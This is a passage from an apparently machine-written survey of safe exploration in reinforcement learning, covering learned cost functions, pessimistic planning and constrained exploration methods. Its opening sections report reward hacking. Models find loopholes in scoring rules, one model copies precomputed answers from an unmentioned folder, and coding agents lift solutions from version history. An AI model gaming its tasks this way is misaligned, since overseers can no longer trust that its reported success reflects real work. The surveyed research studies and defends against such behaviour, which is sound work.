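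Larger penalties did not help much. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the negative terms in the scoring rules by factors of up to 20, the model took longer to find its first successful loophole but still found most of them. The same difficulty arises with the unlisted route, which has no stated cost for a larger weight to multiply.

Reducing exploration had a modest effect. In three environments, the model found 70% of the known loopholes on average without any defence and 57% when the researchers made its choice of words less random. This suggests that an agent that explores more finds more loopholes, although random sampling isn't a novelty bonus. The patches may also have acted somewhat like a novelty bonus, since a plan could earn a reward only if it differed from those already forbidden. The *NHL 26* testing tool found new ways to score by a similar method.

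All of this took place in simulation, and a language model judged whether two loopholes were the same. Its judgments matched those of human annotators in 93 of 100 sampled comparisons.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that closing loopholes worked much better. He gave 13 language models multi-step tasks with tools, such as searching logs or training a small classifier, and recorded how often they took illegitimate shortcuts. One model copied precomputed answers from a folder that the task had not mentioned, but solved the task honestly when he removed the folder. After Thaman removed access to such files, protected the grading code, checked each step and randomised intermediate results, the rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

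Two differences probably explain most of the contrast. Each of Thaman's patches removed the opportunity for a whole class of shortcuts, whereas many of the patches in Liu and colleagues' simulation covered only a particular wording. Thaman also used finished models and did not train them against the hardened tasks, so they were not rewarded for finding a way around his changes. He expects diminishing returns as models improve. Exploits also became more common when he made the honest solution harder, rising from 0% to 1.8% for one model.

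Developers who train such systems do write broad patches. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes programming agents that copied the correct solution from a project's version history, from leftover build files or from a second copy of the source code. The developers removed all of these together, along with any installed copies of the project, and protected the test files. They treated the separate tricks as one problem, because in each case the agent could find the answer somewhere in its environment. This approach works when someone can recognise what the leaks have in common.

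### Listing what is allowed

Arbital recommends listing the plans that are permitted instead of those that are forbidden. The system would consider only plans in conservative categories that people have actively approved, so unfamiliar options would be prohibited by default.

The choice between listing forbidden states and listing allowed states matters more when the agent gets a novelty bonus. A list of forbidden states permits the states that nobody has considered, and the bonus rewards them highly. With a list of allowed states, the bonus can only draw the agent towards unfamiliar states that someone has approved. If a robot faces ten unlisted hazards, a list of forbidden routes is complete only after ten accidents. A list of allowed routes can start with just the familiar route and cause no accidents, but the robot can't use any other route, even a harmless one, until a person inspects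 it.

The better choice depends on how the effort of inspection compares with the harm from an accident. If harmless routes vastly outnumber hazards and accidents are minor, inspecting every route may take more effort than patching is worth avoiding. If one accident can destroy the robot or injure someone, the inspections are worth the effort. A list of allowed routes also blocks hazards the designer forgot, which a list of forbidden routes would leave open. It lets a hazard through only if the designer wrongly approves it, perhaps as part of a category that is too broad.

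Approving each action individually doesn't guarantee that combinations of them are harmless either. Lenat notes that the wargame's rules explicitly allowed damaged ships to trade places with the tenders. Players had used this move only in desperation, near the end of a stalemate, until Eurisko designed a fleet around it.

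## Cost functions learned from feedback on the agent's own behaviour

Instead of writing a patch after each accident, designers could let a program learn from the accidents. People label what the agent did as safe or unsafe, and the program fits a cost function to the labels. The designers then don't have to write rules, but the labels cover only the agent's own trajectories, the sequences of states and actions it has produced. A state that the agent has never visited has no label, so the cost function's blind spots depend closely on the agent's experience.

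The engineers who wrote the delivery robot's costs by hand covered corridors it had never entered but forgot the loading dock it often visited. If the cost function were learned from labels on the robot's trajectories, the new corridors would have no labels and the dock probably would. The states new to the agent still wouldn't exactly match the states with wrong costs, because people may not label every state the agent visits, and the model will extrapolate correctly to some unlabelled states.

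### Spreading one label over many steps

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents a method of this kind, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). Its motivating example is a self-driving car. The car's reward can simply be the time it takes to arrive, but a cost function that covers every aggressive lane change and risky overtake is hard to write. RLSF assumes that each combination of state and action is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1. The designers set the limit on total cost in advance.

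In each round of RLSF training, the agent collects a batch of trajectories with its current policy. An evaluator, either a person or a program, labels some of these trajectories in segments of a fixed length. A segment is labelled unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. RLSF then trains a cost model on all the labels so far, uses it to estimate the cost of every trajectory in the batch, and updates the policy with a standard constrained method.

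A label on a long segment doesn't reveal which step was to blame. The obvious approach is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these together, but the product shrinks quickly. If the model gives each of 500 steps a 99% chance of being safe, the whole segment has a chance of only $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%. Chirra and colleagues found that training on such products was unstable. RLSF instead copies the segment's label onto every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. The best-fitting probability that a step is safe is then

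$$p = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b},$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often that state and action occur in safe and unsafe segments. The inferred cost is 1 if $p$ is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an ordinary patch of floor appears 300 times in safe segments and 40 times in unsafe ones. Its $p$ is 0.88, so the model correctly assigns it no cost. An unsafe step cannot appear in a safe segment, so its $p$ is 0. But a harmless spot beside a hazard might appear twice in safe segments and five times in unsafe ones. Its $p$ is 0.29, so the model wrongly treats it as unsafe.

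Chirra and colleagues prove that this ideal classifier may overestimate cost but never underestimates it, so a policy that stays within the limit on inferred cost also stays within the limit on true cost. However, the proof assumes that every state has feedback. For a state with no labels, $d_g$ and $d_b$ are both zero and the formula is undefined. The neural network used in practice still produces an estimate there, and that estimate could be too low. The guarantee therefore rules out missing costs only in states with correct labels.

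### Novelty decides what the evaluator sees

Labelling every trajectory would take too long, so RLSF shows the evaluator all the novel trajectories and no others. A state is novel if it has never appeared in the feedback data, and a trajectory is novel if it contains at least $e$ novel states, where the designers choose $e$.

In continuous environments, RLSF first groups states that it will count as the same. It multiplies each state's list of readings by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results as the state's code. States that point in similar directions tend to get the same code, and RLSF counts how often each code has appeared in the feedback. The code doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every reading leaves it unchanged.

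Earlier exploration methods used counts of this kind to reward agents for reaching rare states. RLSF uses the count only to decide whether to show a trajectory to the evaluator, and it trains the policy on the task reward and the inferred cost. An agent that enters a new area may therefore trigger a request for labels, but it receives no extra reward for doing so.

The count also differs from the agent's own familiarity with a state. If $e$ is greater than 1, an agent could repeatedly pass a small hazard on an otherwise familiar route without triggering a request. The agent would become familiar with the hazard while the cost model still had no feedback on it.

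Chirra and colleagues tested whether novelty predicts errors. After 250,000 training steps, they let the agent act for another 50,000 steps and compared the cost model's predictions with the labels. The predictions were less accurate on novel trajectories. This is direct evidence that the cost model performs worse where it has little data, whereas the earlier cases only allowed us to infer this. But accuracy counts overestimates and underestimates alike, so the test doesn't show whether the *missing* cost was larger on novel trajectories.

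### Results against a known cost

Most of the experiments used Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with built-in costs, and similar environments. In the Circle tasks, a robot must drive around a circle without crossing two boundaries. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. In the Goal and Push tasks, a robot must avoid obstacles. The table compares RLSF with a standard method that had access to the true cost.

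| Task | Return, cost known | Return, cost learned | Violations or cost, cost known | Violations or cost, cost learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.40% of steps | 1.90% of steps |
| Car Circle | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.84% of steps | 0.54% of steps |
| Walker2d | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% of steps | 0.05% of steps |
| Point Goal (limit 40) | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Car Goal (limit 40) | 27.4 | 24.3 | 41.7 | 41.3 |
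| Point Push (limit 35) | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 | 30.5 |

RLSF was usually about as safe as the method that used the true cost, but it earned less reward. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RLSF, because its figures are averages of six runs while the others come from the best run. Two other methods that learned from feedback mostly did worse, even though they received labels for every trajectory.

The driving experiments covered a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking into oncoming traffic. The true cost depended on speed, position and distance from other cars. Agents trained with RLSF violated the cost constraint about as rarely as agents trained with the true cost, and far less often than an agent trained on reward alone.

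The number of trajectories the evaluator saw ranged from about 650 to 7,900, and was at most about 4,200 where one label covered a whole episode. But in the obstacle and driving tasks, the evaluator labelled every step. Point Goal's 7,892 trajectories had up to 1,000 steps each, or up to nearly eight million labels in total. No person could provide that many, and in these experiments a script produced the labels from the true cost.

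Selecting queries by novelty made the labels more useful. In one comparison, the agent learned better from about 1,950 queries selected this way than from 2,000 chosen at random or by the model's uncertainty. Queries also became rarer during training, without a set schedule, because fewer trajectories were new.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) does not assume that the designers know the cost limit. An evaluator only accepts or rejects a trajectory, or its opening part, and a model estimates the probability that the agent has not yet broken the unknown rule. If a step lowers this probability from 0.95 to 0.38, it multiplies the probability by 0.4 and so has a cost of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$. If 90% of trajectories must be acceptable, the limit on the average total cost is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$.

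Low and colleagues' method kept the average true cost below the limit of 25 on all eight tasks in their main comparison. It used fewer labelled trajectories than RLSF on six of them, including Walker2d, where it used 5,735 and RLSF used 15,227. Chirra and colleagues had reported only about 4,200 for RLSF on a task of that name, so the size of the saving probably depends on the set-up. Low and colleagues also ran a small test in which a human labelled 100 trajectories per run by whether a simulated robot fell within 150 steps. Their method avoided falls more often than RLSF did.

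TraCeS selects trajectories for feedback when its cost estimate is most uncertain relative to its size. Low and colleagues point out that this isn't the same as measuring epistemic uncertainty with several models. A single model can give a wrong estimate with low uncertainty for a trajectory unlike any it was trained on, and TraCeS might then not select that trajectory. They retrain the model regularly because the policy keeps producing new kinds of trajectories.

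### What a novelty bonus would add

If designers added a novelty bonus to RLSF, the agent would reach unlabelled states sooner, and the evaluator could correct the cost model sooner. But any harm in those states would happen before the correction, because the evaluator sees a trajectory only after the agent has finished it.

The size of this harm depends on how long the agent keeps acting before the labels arrive. In RLSF, one round of data collection is about 50,000 steps, or 50 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the policy doesn't change during a round. Suppose there is one hazard to which the cost model assigns no cost, and the agent enters it in a fraction $q$ of episodes. Suppose also that a single label is enough to make it stay away from the next round onwards. The expected number of rounds until discovery is

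$$\frac{1}{1-(1-q)^{50}},$$

and the expected number of harmful episodes by then is $50q$ times as large.

Suppose $q$ is 0.1% without a bonus. The agent then discovers the hazard after about 20 rounds and causes about one harmful episode. If a bonus raises $q$ to 10%, the agent almost always discovers the hazard in the first round, but causes about five harmful episodes. If the evaluator labelled each episode before the next began, there would be exactly one harmful episode in both cases. So in this example the bonus does extra harm only because the labels arrive late, and shorter rounds would remove most of that extra harm.

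The result is different for hazards that the agent might never have met. If $q$ is 0.001% without a bonus, the agent has less than a 10% chance of entering the hazard in 10,000 episodes, and the expected number of harmful episodes is about 0.1. A bonus that raises $q$ to 10% still causes about five harmful episodes. It gives the designers a label they probably would not have had otherwise, but this agent had little need for the label.

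The label may be more useful to a later agent. Chirra and colleagues took a cost model learned from a simple robot and used it, without further labels, to train a four-legged robot on two of the same tasks. The new robot stayed about as safe as one trained on the true cost, though its returns were somewhat lower. If many robots will use the same cost model, a few accidents in a simulator could be worth accepting to find a rare hazard. Such accidents would be harder to justify if the first robot were working among people.

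A bonus might also correct overestimates. Chirra and colleagues explain that an agent avoids places where the inferred cost is too high, so it never collects the feedback that would lower it. It does visit places where the inferred cost is too low, and the feedback there corrects the estimate. Underestimates therefore tend to disappear after causing harm, while overestimates remain. They suggest that agents became too cautious when RLSF kept only recent feedback partly because of this loop and partly because the model forgot older labels.

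A bonus large enough to overcome a false cost would encourage the agent to test places it had wrongly learned to avoid. But the agent can't tell a false cost from a true one, so the same bonus could lead it back into real hazards. Such a visit might not even produce a new label, because RLSF collects labels only for trajectories with enough states that are new to the feedback data.

Chirra and colleagues measured how often agents violated the true cost, how many trajectories the evaluator saw, and how accurate the cost model was on novel trajectories. They did not train any agent with a novelty bonus, and they did not separate harm done before a label from harm done after it. The claims about faster discovery and about harm before labelling are therefore inferences from how the method works.

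### When the costs are right but the forecast is too low

An agent can also underestimate danger even when every individual cost is correct. To choose an action, it needs to estimate the long-run cost, which is the discounted sum of future costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* attributes many violations during training to errors in this estimate.

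The estimates of long-run cost are noisy, and to reduce its cost an agent prefers the actions with the lowest estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true long-run cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9. Training then uses this low figure to update the estimates for earlier states, which spreads the error. The estimates of two standard methods were consistently lower than the average cost measured over 1,000 episodes.

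Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores states where the agent recently incurred a cost. It then adds an "intrinsic cost" to any state that resembles them,

$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}},$$

where $l_i$ is the distance from $s$ to the $i$-th nearest stored state and $\xi$ is 0.001. If all ten neighbours coincide with $s$, the intrinsic cost is 3.2. It is about 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if they are at a distance of 1. MICE rescales these values and gives them a weight that rises when the long-run cost looks too low and falls when it looks too high. The weight also fades over training so that the estimates can settle at the true values.

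The researchers adapted the formula from a pseudo-count used for novelty bonuses, but the intrinsic cost is high only where the agent has seen many similar unsafe states. A completely new state would receive the full novelty bonus and incur almost no intrinsic cost. MICE can therefore discourage an agent from returning to a known danger, but it gives no warning before the agent first encounters a new kind of danger.

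The main experiments compared MICE with four other methods on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits, over 10 million steps and six runs each. On the navigation tasks, MICE exceeded the cost limit much less than the others and earned similar or better returns. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Another version took the higher of two separately learned cost estimates, which reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it.

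To test whether any extra cost would work as well, the researchers replaced MICE's intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered performance, and the agent violated the limit more often with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the cost estimate by the same amount everywhere, so it doesn't help the agent distinguish dangerous states from safe ones. The benefit of MICE seems to come from adding cost near known hazards rather than from general caution.

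None of this supplies a cost that was left out of the specification. Suppose a robot's cost function correctly assigns a cost of 1 to falling down the stairs, and the robot falls half the time it stands at the top. If it estimates the cost of standing there at 0.2, the estimate is too low, and MICE should help because its memory contains earlier falls. If nobody had assigned a cost to falling, zero would be the correct estimate of the *stated* cost. MICE stores only states with a positive cost, so it would never store the fall, however often it happened. In the experiments, the environment supplied every cost without error.

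An agent with a learned cost function may assign no cost to an unlabelled hazard and also underestimate how often its actions lead to a labelled one. More labels would help with the first problem, and a method like MICE would help with the second.

### Learned constraints outside their training data

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows how a learned constraint can fail in unfamiliar situations. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy studied safety filters, programs that replace a robot's chosen action if it seems likely to end in failure. Their filters use a learned model to predict what will happen next and a classifier to recognise failures.

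In one simulation, a car had to avoid two regions, but the training data never showed it entering one of them. When the car drove toward that region, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place, so a filter relying on this prediction would have let the car continue. The predicted scene also looked familiar, so a check on that scene alone could miss the problem. In a related test where no training drive had entered the unsafe region, such a check correctly classified only 56% of unsafe states. Measuring how much several models disagreed about the effect of an action raised this to 95%.

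Seo and colleagues treat any prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold as a failure. They set the threshold using held-out trajectories similar to the training data, which limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch every new hazard. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, the share of unsafe states that the filter classified correctly fell from 95% to 43%.

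They also tested the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The training data were 3,000 of the arm's own attempts, including failures.

| Filter | Attempts that failed | Attempts that ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high uncertainty | 20% | 8% | 38% |

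The filter that avoided uncertainty prevented a third of the failures that the ordinary filter allowed, but it intervened about five times as often. Since the arm had no novelty bonus, the experiment shows only that a learned classifier can miss failures in unfamiliar situations. A bonus would presumably make the arm act in such situations more often.

Other methods learn constraints from demonstrations by experts who behave safely. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses the fact that an optimal expert passes up a higher reward only if some constraint forbids it. The method generates small hypothetical changes to the expert's actions and marks those that would have earned more reward as violations. This can reveal a hazard on a higher-reward shortcut without an accident. But an expert has no reason to visit places that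 are useless for the task, so avoiding a hazard there provides no evidence of a constraint. A novelty bonus could give an agent a reason to visit those places.

A constraint learned from demonstrations may also depend on the robot that gave them. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) finds that such methods recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which is larger than the set of failures itself. For a car, this includes the stretch of road where it is too late to brake. If a car with weaker brakes used the same constraint, it could be unable to stop in time while still in a state marked as safe.

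The usual precaution is pessimism. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns from 40 human demonstrations per task and keeps its estimates low for states the demonstrations don't cover.

Pessimism keeps a robot in situations its data already covers, so the gaps in that data remain. Seo and colleagues suggest that future work could use their uncertainty measure as an intrinsic reward, so that the robot collects data where its model is weakest. The robot would then be rewarded for entering the same situations that its safety filter treats as failures. Leaving the filter on would block much of that exploration, while turning it off would let the robot explore where its predictions of harm were least reliable.

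## Exploration confined to states believed safe

Several methods let an agent explore only states it has good evidence are safe, rather than switching a safety filter on or off. They expand this set of states as evidence accumulates. A proof about agents that explore without such limits shows why the limits are needed.

### An agent that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that initially treat every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate as possible. The environment never restarts, so some mistakes are permanent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of its expected future rewards.

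A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment $\nu$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to time $t$, and $V^\pi_\nu$ and $V^*_\nu$ are the values of the agent's policy and the best policy from that point on. The standard is modest because it compares the agent only with what is still possible. An agent trapped in a pit meets it, since no policy could do better from there.

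The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1. Under this No Heaven Assumption, the agent can never secure near-perfect rewards permanently, though it may still receive perfect rewards occasionally.

An asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. If an agent pressed a red button ten times and never again, although the button stayed within reach, there would be a second environment that is identical except that the eleventh press brings maximal rewards forever. The agent never makes that press, so its experiences and behaviour are the same in both environments. In the second environment, pressing the button always has a value of 1, while the agent's own value stays below 1 by a gap that never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of presses. It also extends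 from single actions to any computable sequence of actions in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

Suppose that in some recurring situation, a course of action would cause a given event, such as the agent's destruction, with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The agent takes that course infinitely often. The probability that the event still hasn't happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, it is below 1% after 90 attempts. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that no such situation keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself. They reason that almost any capable agent in the real world could do so, and that losing this ability therefore means losing many others. They prove a slightly weaker theorem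 for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

The theorem covers every event, including hazards that a cost function omits and listed hazards whose cost is merely subtracted from the reward. A penalty makes an action look bad on the evidence so far, but the agent must still find out whether the next attempt brings lasting reward. To prevent this, designers would have to forbid the action outright, and the agent would then no longer be asymptotically optimal. It would also remain free to try any hazards the designers forgot to list.

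The theorem gives no time limit for the destruction it predicts, which could take longer than any real machine would run. It also assumes that the agent treats every computable environment as possible, including one where the eleventh press of a button brings permanent bliss. If the designers exclude such environments from the start, the theorem doesn't apply.

### When exploration stops

An agent whose novelty bonus fades with visits may eventually stop trying some options. In the four-route example, a robot with $\beta=1$ stops taking the unlisted hazardous route for good after 25 visits. If that route became excellent on the 26th visit, the robot would never find out, so it isn't asymptotically optimal and the theorem does not apply to it.

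However, the theorem still applies to agents that explore less and less often. Cohen and colleagues discuss three such agents, all of which end up destroyed or incapacitated. One, based on Thompson sampling, repeatedly picks a plausible environment at random and acts for a while as though it were the true one. The other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to learn enough from doing so.

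A robot's long-run chance of survival depends on whether its risky attempts eventually stop. Suppose it tries a risky action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and each attempt has a 5% chance of destroying it. A robot that survived a million steps would make only about 14 attempts on average, but the chance of being destroyed by then is 51%, and it approaches 100% as time goes on. If the probability of trying is $1/t^2$ instead, the robot makes fewer than two attempts on average over all time, and its total chance of destruction is 8%.

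Some bonuses never fade permanently. A common one in simple choice problems is $\sqrt{\ln t / n}$, where $t$ is the total number of choices so far and $n$ is the number of times the agent has chosen the option in question. This bonus grows again for any option the agent neglects, so an agent using it would keep returning to the hazardous route.

An agent that maximises expected reward may stop exploring on its own. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and weights each by its prior probability. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified version with two actions. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either starts giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time or never gives any, each with a prior probability of one half. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100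 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls below 1%. Another attempt would then have a value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

### Keeping a way back

Most theories of exploration avoid the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach any state from any other and so can undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this assumption into a constraint. They call a policy safe at level $\delta$ if an agent can follow it until recalled and then return to its starting state with probability at least $\delta$. Among safe policies, their agent follows the one with the highest sum of reward and exploration bonus. Checking the safety condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it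 efficiently in large environments. They instead use a stricter condition that is easy to compute.

The experiments used grids where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. It earns a larger bonus for a move that reveals more unseen squares. In one grid, the largest bonuses lay to the east, but the way back led through a square of unknown height. One of the five possible heights would have blocked the agent's return, so the move was safe with probability 0.8. With the safety level $\delta$ set to 1, the agent did not go east despite the much higher bonuses there, but it did at a lower safety level.

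The agent discards the unsafe policies before it compares the rest, so no bonus can outweigh this constraint, though one could outweigh a cost in the combined score.

The constraint also helped the agent explore. On randomly generated grids, constrained agents uncovered more squares than unconstrained ones, which often trapped themselves and then uncovered nothing more. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same in a simulation of a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre stretch of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. They measured exploration by how much the entropy of the rover's height map, which reflects its uncertainty about the terrain, fell over 15,000 steps.

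| Safety level | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. These figures come from a single piece of terrain, and the constraint would presumably help less on flatter ground.

Requiring a robot to be able to return home protects it from some hazards that its cost function omits. A rover under this constraint must avoid a crater too steep to climb out of, even if nobody assigned a cost to craters. The rover's model must still allow for the possibility of getting trapped, as the grid agent's did by considering all five heights. The constraint also doesn't prevent damage that leaves the robot mobile, so a gardening robot could crush a flower bed, drive home and still satisfy it.

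### Curiosity within a cost budget

ActSafe, which As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ACTSAFE*, confines exploration with a cost function instead. It learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, along with the model's epistemic uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$ at each state $s$ and action $a$. It also keeps a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of all the models that are still plausible given the data. Before each episode of exploration, it chooses a policy by solving

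$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Bigl[\sum_t \lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f'}\Bigl[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\le d.$$

At first, ActSafe maximises only a novelty bonus, with no task reward. It scores each policy optimistically, using the plausible model $f$ under which the policy would visit the most uncertain situations. It assesses the cost pessimistically, using the plausible model $f'$ that predicts the highest cost, and runs the policy only if this cost is within the budget $d$. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising the task reward and keeps the cost constraint.

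Suppose the budget is 25 and three plausible models predict that a policy will cost 5, 12 and 30. ActSafe rejects the policy, even though the average prediction is below 16. It explores elsewhere, and if the new data rule out the model that predicted 30, it adds the policy to the permitted set.

The guarantee has two parts. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. After enough episodes, ActSafe also finds a policy that is nearly as good as the best one it could reach by enlarging the permitted set step by step. The proof assumes that:

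- the cost and the dynamics change smoothly from one state to the next;
- the dynamics belong to a known class of functions with a known limit on their complexity, so that the uncertainty estimates are reliable;
- random disturbances follow a normal distribution;
- the designers can supply at least one policy that is already safe;
- the cost function is known.

The safety guarantee holds from the first episode, but the guarantee of finding a good policy may take very long to apply. The bound on the number of episodes includes the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. The budget limits only the *expected* cost. With a budget of 25, a policy that incurs no cost in 98 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 1,000 in each of the other two is acceptable, because its average cost is 20.

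In tests on a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes and incurred no cost. A version without pessimism, which planned with only its best estimate of the dynamics, did incur costs, as did OPAX, an earlier method that seeks uncertainty without a constraint. Since the two versions of ActSafe had the same exploration reward, the comparison shows that pessimism prevented the violations. Pessimism also made the agent less successful at the task afterwards.

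For robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues replaced the exact uncertainty estimates with disagreement among several neural networks, so the proof doesn't directly apply. Because an untrained network can't predict danger, they gave each agent 200,000 warm-up steps, less than 5% of the data, in which violations didn't count. After the warm-up, on average over ten runs, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than the methods they compared it with, though one of these earned slightly more reward. On three tasks where the agent earned a reward only for reaching its goal, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued this reward without a novelty bonus. It exceeded the limit once, on one of the tasks. The warm-up is a limitation for a robot that has to learn outside a simulator, because the robot knows least about what is dangerous during those steps.

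### Pressure at the edge of the permitted area

Confined exploration gives an agent reasons to spend time near the boundary of the permitted area. ActSafe has to explore there because it enlarges the permitted set by reducing its uncertainty about policies close to the boundary. No study discussed here measures how much this raises the risk of crossing the boundary, so the following argument is an inference from how the bonuses work.

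An agent that obeys its constraint never visits the forbidden states, so they stay completely novel. If the bonus treats similar states alike, as RND and ActSafe's uncertainty measure do, the permitted states next to them stay fairly novel too. Suppose a robot has visited every part of the permitted floor equally often and earns a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ at each spot, where $n$ counts its visits to any spot within a metre. A spot at the boundary has visited floor on only one side, so its count is half that of a spot in the middle and its bonus is 41% higher. This difference disappears if the bonus counts each spot separately. But whenever new evidence moves the boundary outwards, the newly permitted strip is entirely unvisited, and any novelty bonus will draw the robot there.

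Spending time at the boundary makes small errors more serious. Suppose a corridor leads to a forbidden area and the robot estimates that it may go 10 metres, but the estimate is half a metre off and equally likely to be too long or too short. If the robot spreads its trips evenly over the permitted stretch, on average 2.5% of them end in the forbidden area. If it always goes the full 10 metres, the average is 50%, or 20 times as many.

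Such errors can come from a wrong assumption about how quickly danger increases. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, have a robot measure an unknown quantity $q$, such as the hazard level of the ground, which must stay below a known threshold. They assume a limit on how much $q$ can change with distance. If the threshold is 1, the robot measures 0.6 where it stands, and $q$ can rise by at most 0.2 per metre, then everything within 2 metres is safe. But if $q$ can actually rise by 0.5 per metre, it could reach 1.6 at that distance. The robot must also have a guaranteed way back to its starting area, but returning would not undo a violation on the way out.

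If riskier trajectories are more informative, an agent that maximises information will tend to use up its whole cost budget, and then even a slight underestimate of the cost takes it over the limit. Designers can set the limit lower than necessary, or increasingly penalise policies as they approach it, as ActSafe's planner does with a logarithmic barrier. Both remedies give up some exploration, and they help only if the error in the cost estimate is smaller than the margin they leave.

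### A cost that always reads zero

A wider safety margin can't correct for a hazard that has no stated cost. ActSafe models uncertainty about where an action will lead but takes the cost of each state as given. Its pessimistic forecasts can therefore account for the worst state the robot might reach, but only the worst according to the stated cost.

Suppose a delivery robot has a budget of 0.1 and considers two unfamiliar routes, one past the top of a staircase and the other across a loading dock. On each route, one plausible model predicts a 1% chance of a fall and another predicts 30%. Falling down the stairs has a stated cost of 1, but the designers forgot that the robot could roll off the dock.

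| Route | Chance of a fall | Pessimistic stated cost | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 1% to 30% | 0.30 | No |
| Loading dock | 1% to 30% | 0 | Yes |

The robot is equally uncertain about both falls. At the staircase, this uncertainty raises the pessimistic cost and keeps the robot away. At the dock, it only raises the novelty bonus, so the robot has a reason to go there and no predicted cost to offset it. The constraint also makes the robot more likely to visit the dock, because it removes the staircase as an alternative. After enough trips, the robot's model may correctly predict a 30% chance of rolling off, but the predicted cost will still be zero.

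If the robot has to learn its costs from a signal, pessimism does protect it for a while. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the cost of an unfamiliar area. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the robot assumes the cost is two standard deviations above its estimate. If the hazard is missing from the signal and every reading is zero, then after $n$ readings the pessimistic estimate is

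$$0 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{n+1}}.$$

The pessimistic estimate begins at 2, above the true cost of 1. It falls to exactly 1 after three readings and to 0.2 after 99. These readings could come from similar places nearby, so the robot might become confident about the area before entering it. From the fourth reading onwards, the estimate is too low, and each further reading increases the error. This happens because the signal leaves out the harm, even though the statistics describe the signal correctly.

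Pessimism therefore works better against extrapolation errors than against omissions. An extrapolation error usually occurs where data are sparse, so a well-calibrated model is uncertain there, and accurate labels will correct it. For an omission, new data confirm the error. Shinde and colleagues' robot has the same limit. It learns a quantity it wasn't given in advance, but it can't learn to avoid a harm that $q$ doesn't measure, just as MICE never stores a fall that has no cost.

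The worst-case planner in Lavaland escaped this problem because its uncertainty was about the designer's intentions, which visiting lava does nothing to settle.

### Constraints that arrive after exploration

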